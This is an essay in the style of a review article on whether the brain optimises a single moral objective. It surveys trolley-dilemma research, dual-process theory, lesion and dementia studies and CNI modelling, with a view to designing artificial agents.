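# Does the Human Brain Optimise a Moral Objective? The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and the Design of Artificial Agents

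## What it would mean for the brain to optimise a moral objective

Moral judgment is the capacity to evaluate actions as right or wrong and people as good or bad. People make such judgments even when they have no stake in the matter. As May, Workman and colleagues note in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, a newspaper reader can condemn a distant country for turning away refugees while a neighbour disagrees. Judgment is also separate from conduct, since many people lie or cheat even though they think it wrong, and feel guilty afterwards.

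Neuroscientists and psychologists disagree about how the brain produces moral judgments. Some think it reduces every moral consideration to a single quantity and favours whichever option scores highest. Others think several systems produce the judgment by competing, combining or taking turns. The disagreement matters to people who design artificial agents, because a standard way to build an agent is to specify a quantity and train the agent to maximise it. If human morality isn't based on such a quantity, an agent built this way may copy it badly.

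### The switch and the footbridge

Much of the research uses a few related stories. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) described the driver of a runaway tram whose only choice is which of two tracks to take. The tram will kill five workmen if it takes the first and a single workman if it takes the second. Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man, yet asked why most people are appalled at a judge who frames and executes an innocent man to stop rioters from killing five hostages.

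Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) supplied the two versions that became standard. In the switch dilemma, a bystander sees a trolley heading for five workers and can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track beside a very large man whose body would stop the trolley. Pushing him off would kill him and save the five. Thomson held that the bystander may throw the switch, and reported that everyone she asked said pushing the man was impermissible.

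Psychologists call these cases sacrificial dilemmas, because harming one person would save more people. They label a judgment "utilitarian" if it approves the option with the best total outcome, and "deontological" if it rejects an option for breaking a rule or violating a right. These labels describe only the answer a person gives. Someone who would push the man may have little aversion to harming people, without holding utilitarian views.

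Larger samples show less agreement than Thomson found among her acquaintances. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. Acceptance was higher in the switch case in every country. The visitors had found the site themselves, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the percentages may not reflect the views of whole populations. The order of the two cases looks more reliable than the percentages. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* cites a similar study in 45 countries with broadly consistent results, and adds that acceptance varies considerably between countries.

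### A quantity to maximise

An objective function assigns a number to each available option, and to optimise is to pick the option with the highest number. In a moral objective, the number stands for how right the option is. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, write one out in full. They describe the world at each moment *t* by a state *s(t)*, and give each state a welfare score *U*, which adds up a term for every morally relevant individual and a term for every pair in which one directly affects the other. The value of a course of action α in circumstances ω is then

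$$M^{*}(\alpha,\omega)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,U(s(t))$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later states count for less. The best course of action is the one with the largest total. Kanwal and colleagues leave open which values go into *U*, and nobody could compute the sum exactly for a real decision.

The two trolley cases constrain any such function. Both trade one death for five, so a function that depends only on the number of deaths must rank the options the same way at the switch and on the bridge. Awad and colleagues included only people who had answered every story. In the average country, 81% of them approved of the switch and 51% approved of the push, so at least three in ten approved of the switch and rejected the push. Either these people have a function that also depends on something else, such as how the death comes about, or their judgments do not come from a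 single function.

### Four senses of optimising

"The brain optimises a moral objective" can mean at least four different things, and a person can satisfy one of them while failing another.

In the choice sense, a person optimises a moral objective if their judgments are consistent enough that maximising some function would reproduce them, whatever happens in the brain. According to Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, economists tend to understand utility this way, as a mere representation of a person's preferences, while philosophers tend to treat it as psychologically real. Okasha prefers the psychological reading for describing people, though not for advising them. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, sides with the economists even where the aim is to explain behaviour in everyday psychological terms. For example, a nurse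 might sort casualties with a flowchart that statisticians designed to maximise the number of survivors. The nurse would be optimising in the choice sense, despite only following the arrows and never comparing how many people would survive under each option.

The mechanism sense requires that the brain compute the quantity and that the judgment depend on it. The second condition is needed because a brain could compute a value that has no effect on the verdict. A person can also optimise in this sense but not in the choice sense. For example, a man might always choose the act with the higher computed value, but give strangers' pain less weight when he is tired. If he ranks one act above another in the morning and reverses the ranking at night, a computed value produced each verdict, but no single ranking of the acts fits both.

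In the content sense, the quantity must measure the same moral value in every situation, for example total welfare. A magistrate might compute a score in every case and follow it faithfully, but the score might measure desert in sentencing and need in distributing relief money. A function that takes the type of case as an input would fit all of these decisions, so the magistrate passes the other two tests but fails this one, because the score does not measure the same value in every case.

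In the learning sense of optimisation, a teaching signal such as reward shaped a person's moral dispositions, whether or not the person now pursues that signal. May and colleagues relay the psychologist Fiery Cushman's example of American tourists, who often keep tipping in restaurants abroad where tipping is not customary. Approval at home presumably trained the habit, which persists even where tipping earns no approval.

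### One objective and several systems

The brain could use several systems for moral judgment and still optimise one objective, although the dispute is usually posed as a choice between the two. May and colleagues describe a proposal by the neuroscientist Molly Crockett in which three systems, based on inborn reactions, habit and looking ahead, each cast something like a vote on an action, and the combined votes determine the judgment. If the votes are added together, the three systems contribute to a single objective.

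One system can also serve several aims. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review of the neuroscience of moral convictions, reports that the same general system tracks moral and nonmoral value, with no special neural architecture for moral values. May and colleagues similarly conclude that people seem to use the same machinery to choose a car and to decide whom to blame. A shared valuation system is therefore poor evidence for a single moral value in the content sense.

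Dual-process theory holds that emotional responses and cost-benefit reasoning are distinct processes that can give conflicting answers. This does not by itself rule out the brain optimising a single function. How the two processes' outputs combine matters more. They might simply add up, for example, or one might be able to block an action.

### A weighted sum and a veto

Suppose an act would save *n* people but involves something repugnant, such as pushing a man to his death. Someone who judges by a weighted sum might give each life saved a weight of 1 and the repugnant element a weight of −20, and approve the act if *n* − 20 is above zero. This person refuses to save five people, where the total is −15, but agrees to save 500, where it is +480. Someone who judges by a veto refuses in both cases, because they rule out any act of that kind, however many people it would save.

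The veto has a philosophical precedent in a slogan that Thomson adopts from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that rights "trump" utilities. If an act would infringe someone's right, the fact that it maximises utility is not enough to justify it. Thomson still permits some acts that kill. She thinks throwing the switch probably infringes a right of the one worker but is permissible anyway, because it turns an existing threat onto fewer people by means that do not themselves violate anybody's rights, whereas pushing a man off a bridge is itself such a violation.

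In principle the weighted sum and the veto are quite different. In an experiment they can be impossible to tell apart, because an experiment contains finitely many cases. Suppose the largest number of lives in any question is 500, and raise the aversion from 20 to 501:

| Lives saved | Sum, aversion 20 | Sum, aversion 501 | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −15, refuse | −496, refuse | refuse |
| 500 | +480, accept | −1, refuse | refuse |
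| 502 | +482, accept | +1, accept | refuse |

In the first two rows, a person with an aversion of 501 gives the same answers as a person with a veto. Their answers differ only in the third row, which the experimenter did not ask about. Even if the experimenter had asked, a person with an aversion of 503 would still have matched the person with the veto. In general, if *N* is the largest number of lives in the experiment, any aversion above *N* gives the same answers as a veto. More broadly, any ranking of a finite list of options can be described by a function in the choice sense if it contains no cycles, because one can number the options from worst to best.

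Questions about risk can help distinguish a person who weighs harms from one who vetoes them. If an act carries only a 1% chance of the repugnant outcome, an aversion of 501 counts for 5.01 in expectation, and someone who weighs expected values would accept the act to save six people. Someone with a veto on any such risk would still refuse. But a defender of the veto can reply that it covers only acts that are certain to do the harm, in which case both accounts predict the same choice. Choices alone, then, may not settle whether a person weighs or vetoes, and settling it takes evidence about the process that produces those choices.

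### Three levels of explanation

A distinction from David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, helps to place this difficulty. He described information-processing systems at three levels: the problem a system solves (computational), the procedure it uses (algorithmic) and the physical realisation of that procedure (implementation). *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates these with sorting a list of names. Sorting is the problem. The procedure could be swapping neighbours that are out of order until none remain, or splitting the list, sorting each half and merging them. The realisation could be Python code on a laptop or a person shuffling index cards. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses the example of a cash register, which performs addition at the computational level. That description doesn't specify how the register carries digits or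 whether it runs on gears or chips.

The choice and content senses of optimising both belong to the computational level, though the content sense specifies more of the problem. The mechanism sense is a claim about the procedure and its physical realisation. An aversion of 501 and a veto can give the same answer to every question asked but differ in procedure, as the two ways of sorting do.

Kanwal and colleagues deliberately place their objective at the computational level. They treat ethical theories as strategies that an agent with limited resources uses to approximate that objective, so a mind full of rules and shortcuts would be compatible with a single objective. Whether such a mind counts as optimising depends on the level of analysis. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the boundaries between levels are not sharp. Resource-rational analysis, which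 asks how to make the best use of limited time, information and computation, applies the idea of optimising to the procedure itself. Some researchers who model the mind with neural networks have argued that much of human behaviour may have no explanation at the computational level. If they are right about morality, a moral objective could be a tidy description that corresponds to nothing the brain does.

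### The main brain regions

Six regions come up throughout this research. Each of them does other work besides moral judgment.

| Region | Where it is | Main link to moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) | Low in the middle of the frontal lobes | Valuing options and weighing feelings against other considerations |
| Amygdala | Two almond-shaped clusters deep in the brain | Registering what is significant or threatening, and learning from it |
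| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC) | Upper outer part of the frontal lobes | Controlled, deliberate reasoning |
| Temporoparietal junction (TPJ) | Where the temporal and parietal lobes meet | Thinking about other people's beliefs and intentions |
| Insula | A fold of cortex behind the temples | Responding to rewards and punishments, including unpleasant bodily feelings |
| Striatum | Deep in the brain, below the cortex | Reward, and learning which actions bring it |

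The evidence for these regions is uneven. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) pooled 50 imaging articles, 22 on dilemmas and 28 on plainer moral tasks such as judging a clear transgression, and looked for places where the reported activity clustered more than chance would predict. It found such clustering in the TPJ for both groups of articles, and in the vmPFC for the plainer tasks but not for the dilemmas alone. The amygdala, dlPFC, insula and striatum were missing from both main maps and appeared only in secondary analyses, for instance among regions that tend to be active alongside the main ones. The evidence was stronger for two regions outside the table, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus, than for any of those four.

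### What the methods can show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany the activity of neurons. The simplest design compares two conditions, such as moral and nonmoral questions, to find where the signal differs. Problems arise when researchers infer a mental process from an active region, which is called reverse inference. May and colleagues give the example of the amygdala, which researchers link to fear, motivation and reward. Amygdala activity during a deontological judgment therefore does not show which of these the person felt.

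Some invented numbers show why reverse inference is weak. If 80% of tasks involving fear activate the amygdala, 40% of other tasks do too, and one task in five involves fear, then 16 fear tasks and 32 others out of every 100 will activate it. The chance that a task activating the amygdala involves fear is therefore only one in three. Fu and colleagues tested inference in both directions on a large database of imaging studies. Studies that use the word "moral" commonly report activity in the amygdala, insula and dlPFC, but activity in those three regions did not indicate that a study was about morality. Activity in the vmPFC and TPJ did. Reverse inference still has some value, and May and colleagues accept it where activity in a region fits one theory better than its rival.

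A more demanding design starts from a model. An experimenter varies how many people are in danger and how likely a rescue is to succeed, multiplies the two to get the expected number of lives saved on each trial, and looks for brain regions whose signal tracks this number. A match links the signal to a specific quantity, which comparing conditions alone cannot do, but the link is only a correlation. The signal may reflect attention, which could also rise with the number of lives. The region may receive the value from another region that computes it, and the judgment may not depend on the value.

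Researchers can also compare models using people's judgments. They fit several formulas to the same people's answers and check which predicts best, either penalising formulas with more adjustable numbers or testing them on answers held back from the fitting. The result covers only the formulas compared, and it can't always distinguish a veto from a weighted sum. If a person refuses every sacrifice on offer, a weighted sum with a large aversion to sacrifice fits perfectly, and so does a veto. The penalty would then favour the veto because it has no aversion to adjust, but the veto's simplicity is little evidence of how the person's brain works.

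If people with damage to a brain region make different moral judgments from everyone else, normal moral judgment depends on that region in some way. For example, patients with vmPFC damage approve more sacrifices in the standard dilemmas. But May and colleagues point out that these patients also have blunted emotional responses when they play a card game or decide where to eat, so the damage may have disrupted their decision-making in general. The age at injury matters too. Damage in adulthood impairs moral capacities much less than dysfunction early in development, which suggests that a region can matter more for acquiring morality than for using it later. Natural injuries are also rarely confined to one region.

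Brain stimulation avoids some of these problems, because researchers can choose the site and test healthy volunteers. May and colleagues describe a study in which disrupting the TPJ with magnetic pulses led people to judge failed attempts at harm less harshly, focusing more on the harmless outcome and less on the malicious intent. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* cites further experiments in which stimulating the TPJ or the dlPFC changed how people settled conflicts between money and a moral consideration. These experiments show that judgment depends on a region, but not what the region computes. The most convincing evidence for the mechanism sense would combine a signal that tracks the value in a model with a disturbance of that signal that shifts people's judgments as the model predicts.

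## Emotional response and cost-benefit reasoning as separate processes

Dual-process theory, whose main proponent is the psychologist Joshua Greene, is the best-known account of how people judge sacrificial dilemmas. In *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, Greene (2009) claims that automatic emotional responses cause characteristically deontological judgments, while controlled cognitive processes, which take attention and effort, cause characteristically utilitarian ones. In the theory the two processes operate independently, as Patil and colleagues (2021) stress, so a person can feel horror at pushing a man off a bridge and still be good at comparing one death with five.

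The argument for the theory has four steps:

1. An act such as pushing the man provokes an emotional aversion, which makes people reject it.
2. A comparison of the deaths on each side favours the act, and making that comparison takes effort.
3. Weakening the emotion should therefore lead people to accept more sacrifices, and occupying their attention should lead them to accept fewer, or to take longer over accepting.
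4. Both changes occur, and each can occur without the other, so two distinct processes are at work.

### The imaging experiments

In *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment*, Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) scanned volunteers in two experiments while they judged a range of dilemmas. "Personal" moral dilemmas resembled the footbridge case, "impersonal" ones resembled the switch case, and others had no moral content. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus, which the researchers linked to emotion. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in frontal and parietal areas that they linked to working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind. In the second experiment, people took especially long to call a personal harm appropriate. The researchers compared this delay to the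 Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. People who approved of pushing the man apparently needed time to overcome a feeling against it.

McGuire and colleagues reanalysed Greene's reaction times and traced the delay in approving personal harm to a few dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of people approved of the act. Without those dilemmas, people were slower over personal cases than impersonal ones whether or not they approved. Greene accepted that the reanalysis had overturned his interpretation, but replied that dual-process theory does not depend on the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas.

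In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critical review of the theory, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) point out a different weakness in the scans. The 2001 experiments compared types of story, so they couldn't show that accepting and rejecting a sacrifice engage different regions. Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004), in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, came closer by comparing judgments within the personal dilemmas, such as whether to kill a crying baby to save a group of townspeople. Difficult cases produced more activity than easy ones in the dlPFC and the anterior cingulate, which many researchers link to detecting conflict between responses. Part of the dlPFC was also more active when people approved of the harm than when they rejected it. However, activity in a region the researchers had linked to emotion also predicted approval. They conceded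 that this challenged "the overly simple view" that utilitarian judgments belong wholly to cognition and other judgments to emotion.

Quinlan and Cohen call the reasoning from these scans circular. They argue that to treat an approval as the product of utilitarian reasoning, a researcher must assume that people reason only in utilitarian or deontological ways, that each way always favours the same answer, and that neither ever goes wrong. If half of a group accepts a sacrifice, those people might have reasoned about consequences while the rest reasoned about duties, which is the usual interpretation. The same split could also arise if everyone answered at random, or if everyone tried to work out the best outcome and half made a mistake. A researcher who excludes these possibilities from the start can't use the answers as evidence for two kinds of reasoning.

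The criticism is fair when a researcher infers the kind of reasoning someone used from their answer and from activity in a brain region with many functions. But it does not refute the whole theory. Activity in the dlPFC correlates with approval regardless of how the answers are labelled. The theory also needs only that emotion makes rejection more likely, so it allows for mistakes and other influences.

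### Mental load and speed

Because brain scans yield only correlations, Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, tried to interfere with the reasoning itself. Volunteers read each dilemma while digits scrolled across the screen, and in one condition they also had to press a key whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed people down when they approved of a sacrifice but not when they rejected one, as the dual-process theory predicts. However, it did not change how many sacrifices people approved, though one might expect it to if they needed the effort to reach a utilitarian verdict at all.

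Later results conflict. Quinlan and Cohen describe an experiment by Trémolière and Bonnefon in which people judged dilemmas while remembering a pattern of dots. A heavier memory load reduced approval of killing one person to save five, but had no effect when the killing would save 500. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, ran a much larger test with 1,102 people. Those who had to answer quickly gave utilitarian answers in 48.6% of dilemmas, compared with 45.3% for those who had to wait. The difference was not significant, and its direction was opposite to the theory's prediction. A separate experiment with 311 people found no significant effect of mental load either. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) says the matter is still debated, and cites an experiment in which memorising digits did reduce utilitarian choices. If load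 does change which answer people give, the effect is probably small or confined to certain tasks.

The psychologist Wim De Neys disputes the idea that the emotional response comes first and slower reasoning then corrects it. He and Bence Bago asked people for the first answer that came to mind, then let them think and answer again. In about 74% of cases people approved of the sacrifice both times, in 11% they switched from rejecting it to approving it, and in 10% they rejected it both times. So in 87.5% of the cases where people finally approved, they had also approved in their first answer. De Neys concludes that these dilemmas produce two conflicting intuitions.

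In a 2023 reply, Greene gave up the claim that one response starts before the other, and allowed that comparing five lives with one may take little deliberation. He still holds that distinct processes produce the two responses, and that people reject the act because they feel it is wrong and approve of it because they explicitly grasp its costs and benefits. His evidence for this comes mainly from patients with brain damage. The theory therefore depends much less on the second step of the original argument, that the comparison takes effort.

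### Damage to the vmPFC

Quinlan and Cohen challenge the theory's defenders to name a result that it rules out. The claim that emotion causes people to reject sacrifices rules out finding that people with blunted emotions judge as everyone else does, which is what we should find if the emotion merely follows from the judgment.

Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested this prediction in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007). They compared six patients with adult-onset damage to the vmPFC on both sides of the brain with 12 healthy people and 12 patients whose damage lay outside the regions thought important for emotion. All six vmPFC patients had abnormally weak skin-conductance responses to disturbing pictures. Skin conductance rises with sweating, which increases with emotional arousal. A clinician rated five of the six as severely impaired in empathy,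 embarrassment and guilt. The vmPFC patients' general intelligence was largely intact.

Everyone answered 50 questions of the form "Would you … in order to …?" Of these, 18 had no moral content, 11 were impersonal and 21 were personal. The groups did not differ significantly on the non-moral and impersonal questions. On the personal ones, the odds that a vmPFC patient would endorse the act were 2.81 times those of a healthy person and 3.30 times those of a patient with other damage.

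Koenigs and colleagues then divided the personal scenarios into eight "low-conflict" cases, on which almost everyone in the comparison groups agreed, and 13 "high-conflict" cases. The vmPFC patients rejected the act in all eight low-conflict cases, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. In the high-conflict cases, such as smothering one's baby to save a number of people, their odds of endorsing the act were 4.70 times those of the healthy group and 5.38 times those of the other patients. If 50% of the healthy group endorsed an act, an odds ratio of 4.70 would mean that about 82% of the vmPFC patients did. The vmPFC group also endorsed the act more often in each of the 13 cases.

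Ciaramelli and colleagues reported a similar selective change in 2007, as other groups have since. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018), a review of lesion studies, reports that vmPFC patients make these decisions faster than other people and with weaker skin responses. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people with stronger skin responses to such dilemmas are less inclined to endorse the harm.

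This is good evidence that something in the vmPFC helps to make people reject sacrifices, but it is less clear that emotion in general is responsible. Healthy raters found the low-conflict cases about as emotionally charged as the high-conflict ones, yet patients with blunted emotions still rejected every selfish harm. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit norms, which they still knew. If so, a person can reject a terrible act without much of the usual feeling, and rejection depends less closely on emotion than the short statement of the theory implies.

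Patients with vmPFC damage can also react too strongly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, in which case both get nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that vmPFC patients reject unfair offers more often than other people, and concludes that a simple account based on altered emotion is inadequate. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage blunts sympathetic emotions such as guilt and compassion but leaves frustration poorly controlled. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on which emotion a task provokes.

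The game also involves real money, whereas the dilemmas are imaginary. Quinlan and Cohen cite an experiment by Bostyn and colleagues in which people could press a button to divert an electric shock from five mice to one. Of those who believed the mice were real, 16% let the shock go to the five, compared with 34% of those who read about the same choice. It is unknown whether vmPFC patients would act on their answers to the dilemmas.

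Quinlan and Cohen report that five professional philosophers examined a set of these dilemmas, which later researchers had adapted from Greene's, and found that only 48% of the personal dilemmas and 45% of the impersonal ones offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option. The high-conflict results are therefore more informative than the totals.

### Damage to the hippocampus

The hippocampus lies deep in the temporal lobe and supports memory and the ability to imagine scenes. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave the same 50 scenarios, with minor changes of wording, to five men with damage to the hippocampus on both sides and to 11 healthy men. The patients approved of 33.8% of the sacrifices in the high-conflict scenarios, while the healthy men approved of 65.0%. The groups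 did not differ significantly on the other types of scenario.

The healthy men often said that they had pictured the scene vividly, recoiled from the killing and then thought about the lives it would save. The patients tended not to picture the scene and attributed their answers to gut feeling. McCormick and colleagues propose that the patients couldn't imagine the future benefits well enough to overcome their aversion. The patients' skin responses were stronger than the healthy men's in every type of scenario, including those with no moral content, such as one about steering a turnip harvester. This extra arousal seems to fit the proposal, but it is weak evidence that a moral emotion overwhelmed the patients, because it was not specific to harming people.

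Each group of patients is best compared with its own controls, because approval among healthy people evidently varies a lot between samples. The difference between the hippocampal patients' 33.8% approval and the 70.5% that McCormick and colleagues give for the earlier vmPFC patients is statistically significant, but the healthy men in the hippocampal study were at 65.0%, close to the vmPFC patients. The effect of hippocampal damage is also uncertain. Craver and colleagues found no lower approval in patients whose damage included the hippocampus but may have extended beyond it. McCormick and colleagues suggest that the wording may explain this, since Craver's participants said what was morally acceptable and theirs said what they would do. Greene cites a later study that found more rejections after hippocampal damage, and another that found the same after damage to the basolateral part of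 the amygdala, which contributes to goal-directed decisions.

Even if both lesion effects are real, a single process with a movable threshold could produce them. Researchers usually infer separate processes when one kind of damage impairs task A and spares task B, and another kind does the reverse. Here the two kinds of damage shift a single measure, the rate of approval, in opposite directions.

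Quinlan and Cohen defend a theory of this kind, psychological value theory, which Cohen and colleagues developed. It holds that a person compares the perceived values of the two options, which fluctuate from moment to moment, and accumulates evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. On this theory, people approve of fewer sacrifices on the footbridge because they start with a bias towards doing nothing. According to Quinlan and Cohen, the model accounts for over 90% of the variation in choices and response times in experiments across several cultures. Damage to the vmPFC might reduce the bias and hippocampal damage might increase it, but this would not explain why a poor ability to imagine scenes should make anyone more biased towards inaction. The patients' own accounts fit better with two separable contributions, one from an aversion to the act and one from a grasp of its benefits,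 although reports from five patients are weak evidence.

### Dementia

Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, reviewed 17 studies, 12 of which included people with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, a progressive disease that attacks the frontal and anterior temporal lobes and changes personality and social conduct early on. They conclude that these patients consistently show a utilitarian bias and reduced empathy, whereas people with Alzheimer's disease usually keep their aversion to harming others. In a study by Fong and colleagues, for example, 10 frontotemporal patients were more willing than 11 Alzheimer's patients and 13 healthy people to cause harm in a personal dilemma, but not in an impersonal one. They were also less aroused by the personal dilemma. The contrast with Alzheimer's disease suggests that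 general mental decline does not cause this bias.

"Consistently" is too strong for the studies under review. Strikwerda-Brown and colleagues found that 26 frontotemporal patients made normal decisions, even though 61.5% reported feeling "extremely good" after difficult ones. The theory would not predict normal judgments alongside such a large change in emotion. Van den Stock and colleagues found increased approval of acts in low-conflict dilemmas, the type in which the vmPFC patients of Koenigs and colleagues had rejected every act. In a study of seven patients by Antoniou and colleagues, utilitarian answers were associated with positive feelings and a wish to help, not with detachment. Several of the 12 studies measured moral emotions or knowledge of social norms rather than responses to sacrificial dilemmas. Capitani and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed widely and that many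 samples were small. The dementia evidence supports a link between frontal degeneration and abnormal moral judgment, but it is only weak evidence that cost-benefit reasoning determines judgments when emotion is lost.

### Consequences, norms and inaction

*Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* notes that, under dual-process theory, either stronger cognitive control or weaker emotion would raise the rate of utilitarian answers. Responses to the standard dilemmas are also ambiguous because rejecting the sacrifice always means doing nothing, so a person who dislikes intervening in anything will look like a deontologist.

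The CNI model, which Bertram Gawronski and colleagues introduced in 2017, separates these possibilities by varying whether a dilemma's consequences favour acting or not acting, and whether a moral norm forbids the act or requires it, for example to stop someone else from doing harm. As Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) explain in *Norm conflicts and morality*, the model assumes that a person answers according to the consequences with probability *C*. If they don't, they follow the norm with probability *N*. If they do neither, they do nothing with probability *I* and act with probability 1 − *I*.

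Imagine a group with *C* = 0.2, *N* = 0.5 and *I* = 0.5, and then change one of the three numbers at a time:

| Situation | Probability of acting | Original group | *C* rises to 0.47 | *N* falls to 0 | *I* falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the act, consequences favour it | $C+(1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Norm forbids the act, consequences oppose it | $(1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 20% | 13% | 40% | 40% |
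| Norm requires the act, consequences favour it | $C+(1-C)N+(1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 80% | 87% | 60% | 100% |
| Norm requires the act, consequences oppose it | $(1-C)N+(1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 60% | 40% | 40% | 80% |

The top row is the standard sacrificial dilemma. Greater concern for consequences, complete indifference to norms and the loss of any reluctance to act each raise approval there from 40% to 60%, so a single utilitarian-or-deontological score can't distinguish them. Using the other rows as well makes it possible to separate them. Subtracting the second row from the first gives *C*, and subtracting the second from the fourth gives (1 − *C*)*N*, from which *N* and then *I* can be calculated.

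The distinction changes conclusions about people with more psychopathic traits. Studies with the traditional dilemmas found that they make more utilitarian choices. But according to Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, studies with the CNI model tend to find that they are less sensitive to both norms and consequences, which does not fit a utilitarian outlook.

The vmPFC patients rejected the act in every low-conflict scenario, and these scenarios roughly match the second row of the table. People who had lost all regard for norms, or all reluctance to act, should have accepted some of these acts. On a literal reading of the model, the patients' extra approvals would therefore reflect greater sensitivity to consequences. This inference is only tentative, because the low-conflict and high-conflict scenarios had different stories and Koenigs and colleagues did not systematically vary whether a norm forbade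 or required the act.

The hint also depends on a questionable feature of the CNI model. If a person responds to consequences at all, the model has consequences determine the judgment, however strongly the person feels bound by a conflicting norm. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer object that this leaves no place for feeling torn. They also doubt that one value of *C* can cover every dilemma, because the benefit ranges from saving five lives to avoiding mild discomfort. A norm also need not have the same force when it forbids a person's own act as when it requires the person to reverse somebody else's.

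Their earlier CNIS model lets people skip a dilemma when they are uncertain. The extra response supplies enough data to estimate *C* separately for each of the four situations and *N* separately for each type of norm, and the version with these separate values gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. The new CNIS Conflict model adds a step for dilemmas in which norms and consequences disagree. A person may notice the conflict, and then either skip or resolve it. The chance of resolving it in favour of consequences is

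$$\frac{C}{C+N}$$

so with *C* = 0.6 and *N* = 0.2 it is three in four. In their experiments, people experienced more conflict in some conditions than in others, which the CNI model can't accommodate, and Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer recommend letting people opt out of dilemmas that leave them torn.

Quinlan and Cohen's more basic objection is that the CNI model leaves no room for error once a person responds to consequences or norms, so it counts every mistake as a lack of moral concern. The Conflict model partly answers this objection by making the outcome of a conflict probabilistic.

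Research using the CNI model has nevertheless produced a result that dual-process theory did not predict. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports three experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. Some participants had to think about reasons for their answers and others had to rely on intuition. Thinking about reasons raised sensitivity to norms in all three experiments, but sensitivity to consequences in only one. In the third experiment, participants who thought about their intuitions showed no similar increase in sensitivity to norms, and the time people spent deliberating did not consistently account for the effect. The experiments did not control which reasons participants thought about, and the estimates depend on the CNI model's assumptions. Still, if only an automatic emotional response supported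 norms, thinking about reasons should not have strengthened their influence, so deliberation can apparently support norms as well as cost-benefit reasoning.

### Two processes and two objectives

The lesion studies make it likely that at least two separable contributions affect these judgments, but they don't show that the brain has two objectives. Suppose a person judges by a weighted sum, with 1 for each life saved and −8 for the act of killing. This person refuses to kill one to save five (−3) but agrees to kill one to save ten (+2). Damage that halves the aversion to killing would make the person accept the sacrifice for five (+1). Damage that halves the weight of each life would make the person refuse the sacrifice for ten (−3). A single weighted sum can therefore produce both lesion effects.

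With two objectives, each process would rank the options by its own quantity, and no common quantity would settle their disagreements. For instance, the aversion might act as a veto that vmPFC damage removes. The existing lesion results fit this account as well as they fit a single objective. Raising the number of lives at stake would distinguish the two accounts only if healthy people who refuse at first eventually approve, which could not happen under a veto. Shenhav and Greene instead looked for a place in the healthy brain where the two responses are combined.

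Of the four senses of optimising, this evidence bears mainly on the mechanism sense. It is evidence against the view that the brain computes only the number of lives saved, but it doesn't show whether the brain combines the aversion to killing and the benefits into one quantity. It bears little on the choice sense, because these studies report how often groups approve of sacrifices and don't test whether each person's answers are consistent with one another. It also doesn't settle the content sense, because patients would give the same answers whether the aversion is part of what a person values in every situation or interferes with the pursuit of something else. The experiments don't address the learning sense, because none of them examined how people came to have the aversion.

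## How moral value is learned from actions and from outcomes

Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett proposed in 2013 that moral dilemmas bring two ways of learning value into conflict. In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, Cushman (2013) argues that dual-process theory contrasts emotion with cost-benefit reasoning too sharply. Knowing that five people are more than one doesn't move anyone to act unless they also care about the five, so the reasoning process must involve feeling. The emotional process must also handle information, because it responds to details such as whether the agent uses the victim's body to stop the trolley. Cushman therefore distinguishes the two processes by whether they assign value to actions, such as hitting someone, or to outcomes, such as a broken nose.

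### Stored and calculated values

Both processes have counterparts in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward. A model-free learner stores a value for each action in each situation and adjusts it after every result:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\,[\,r-Q(s,a)\,]$$

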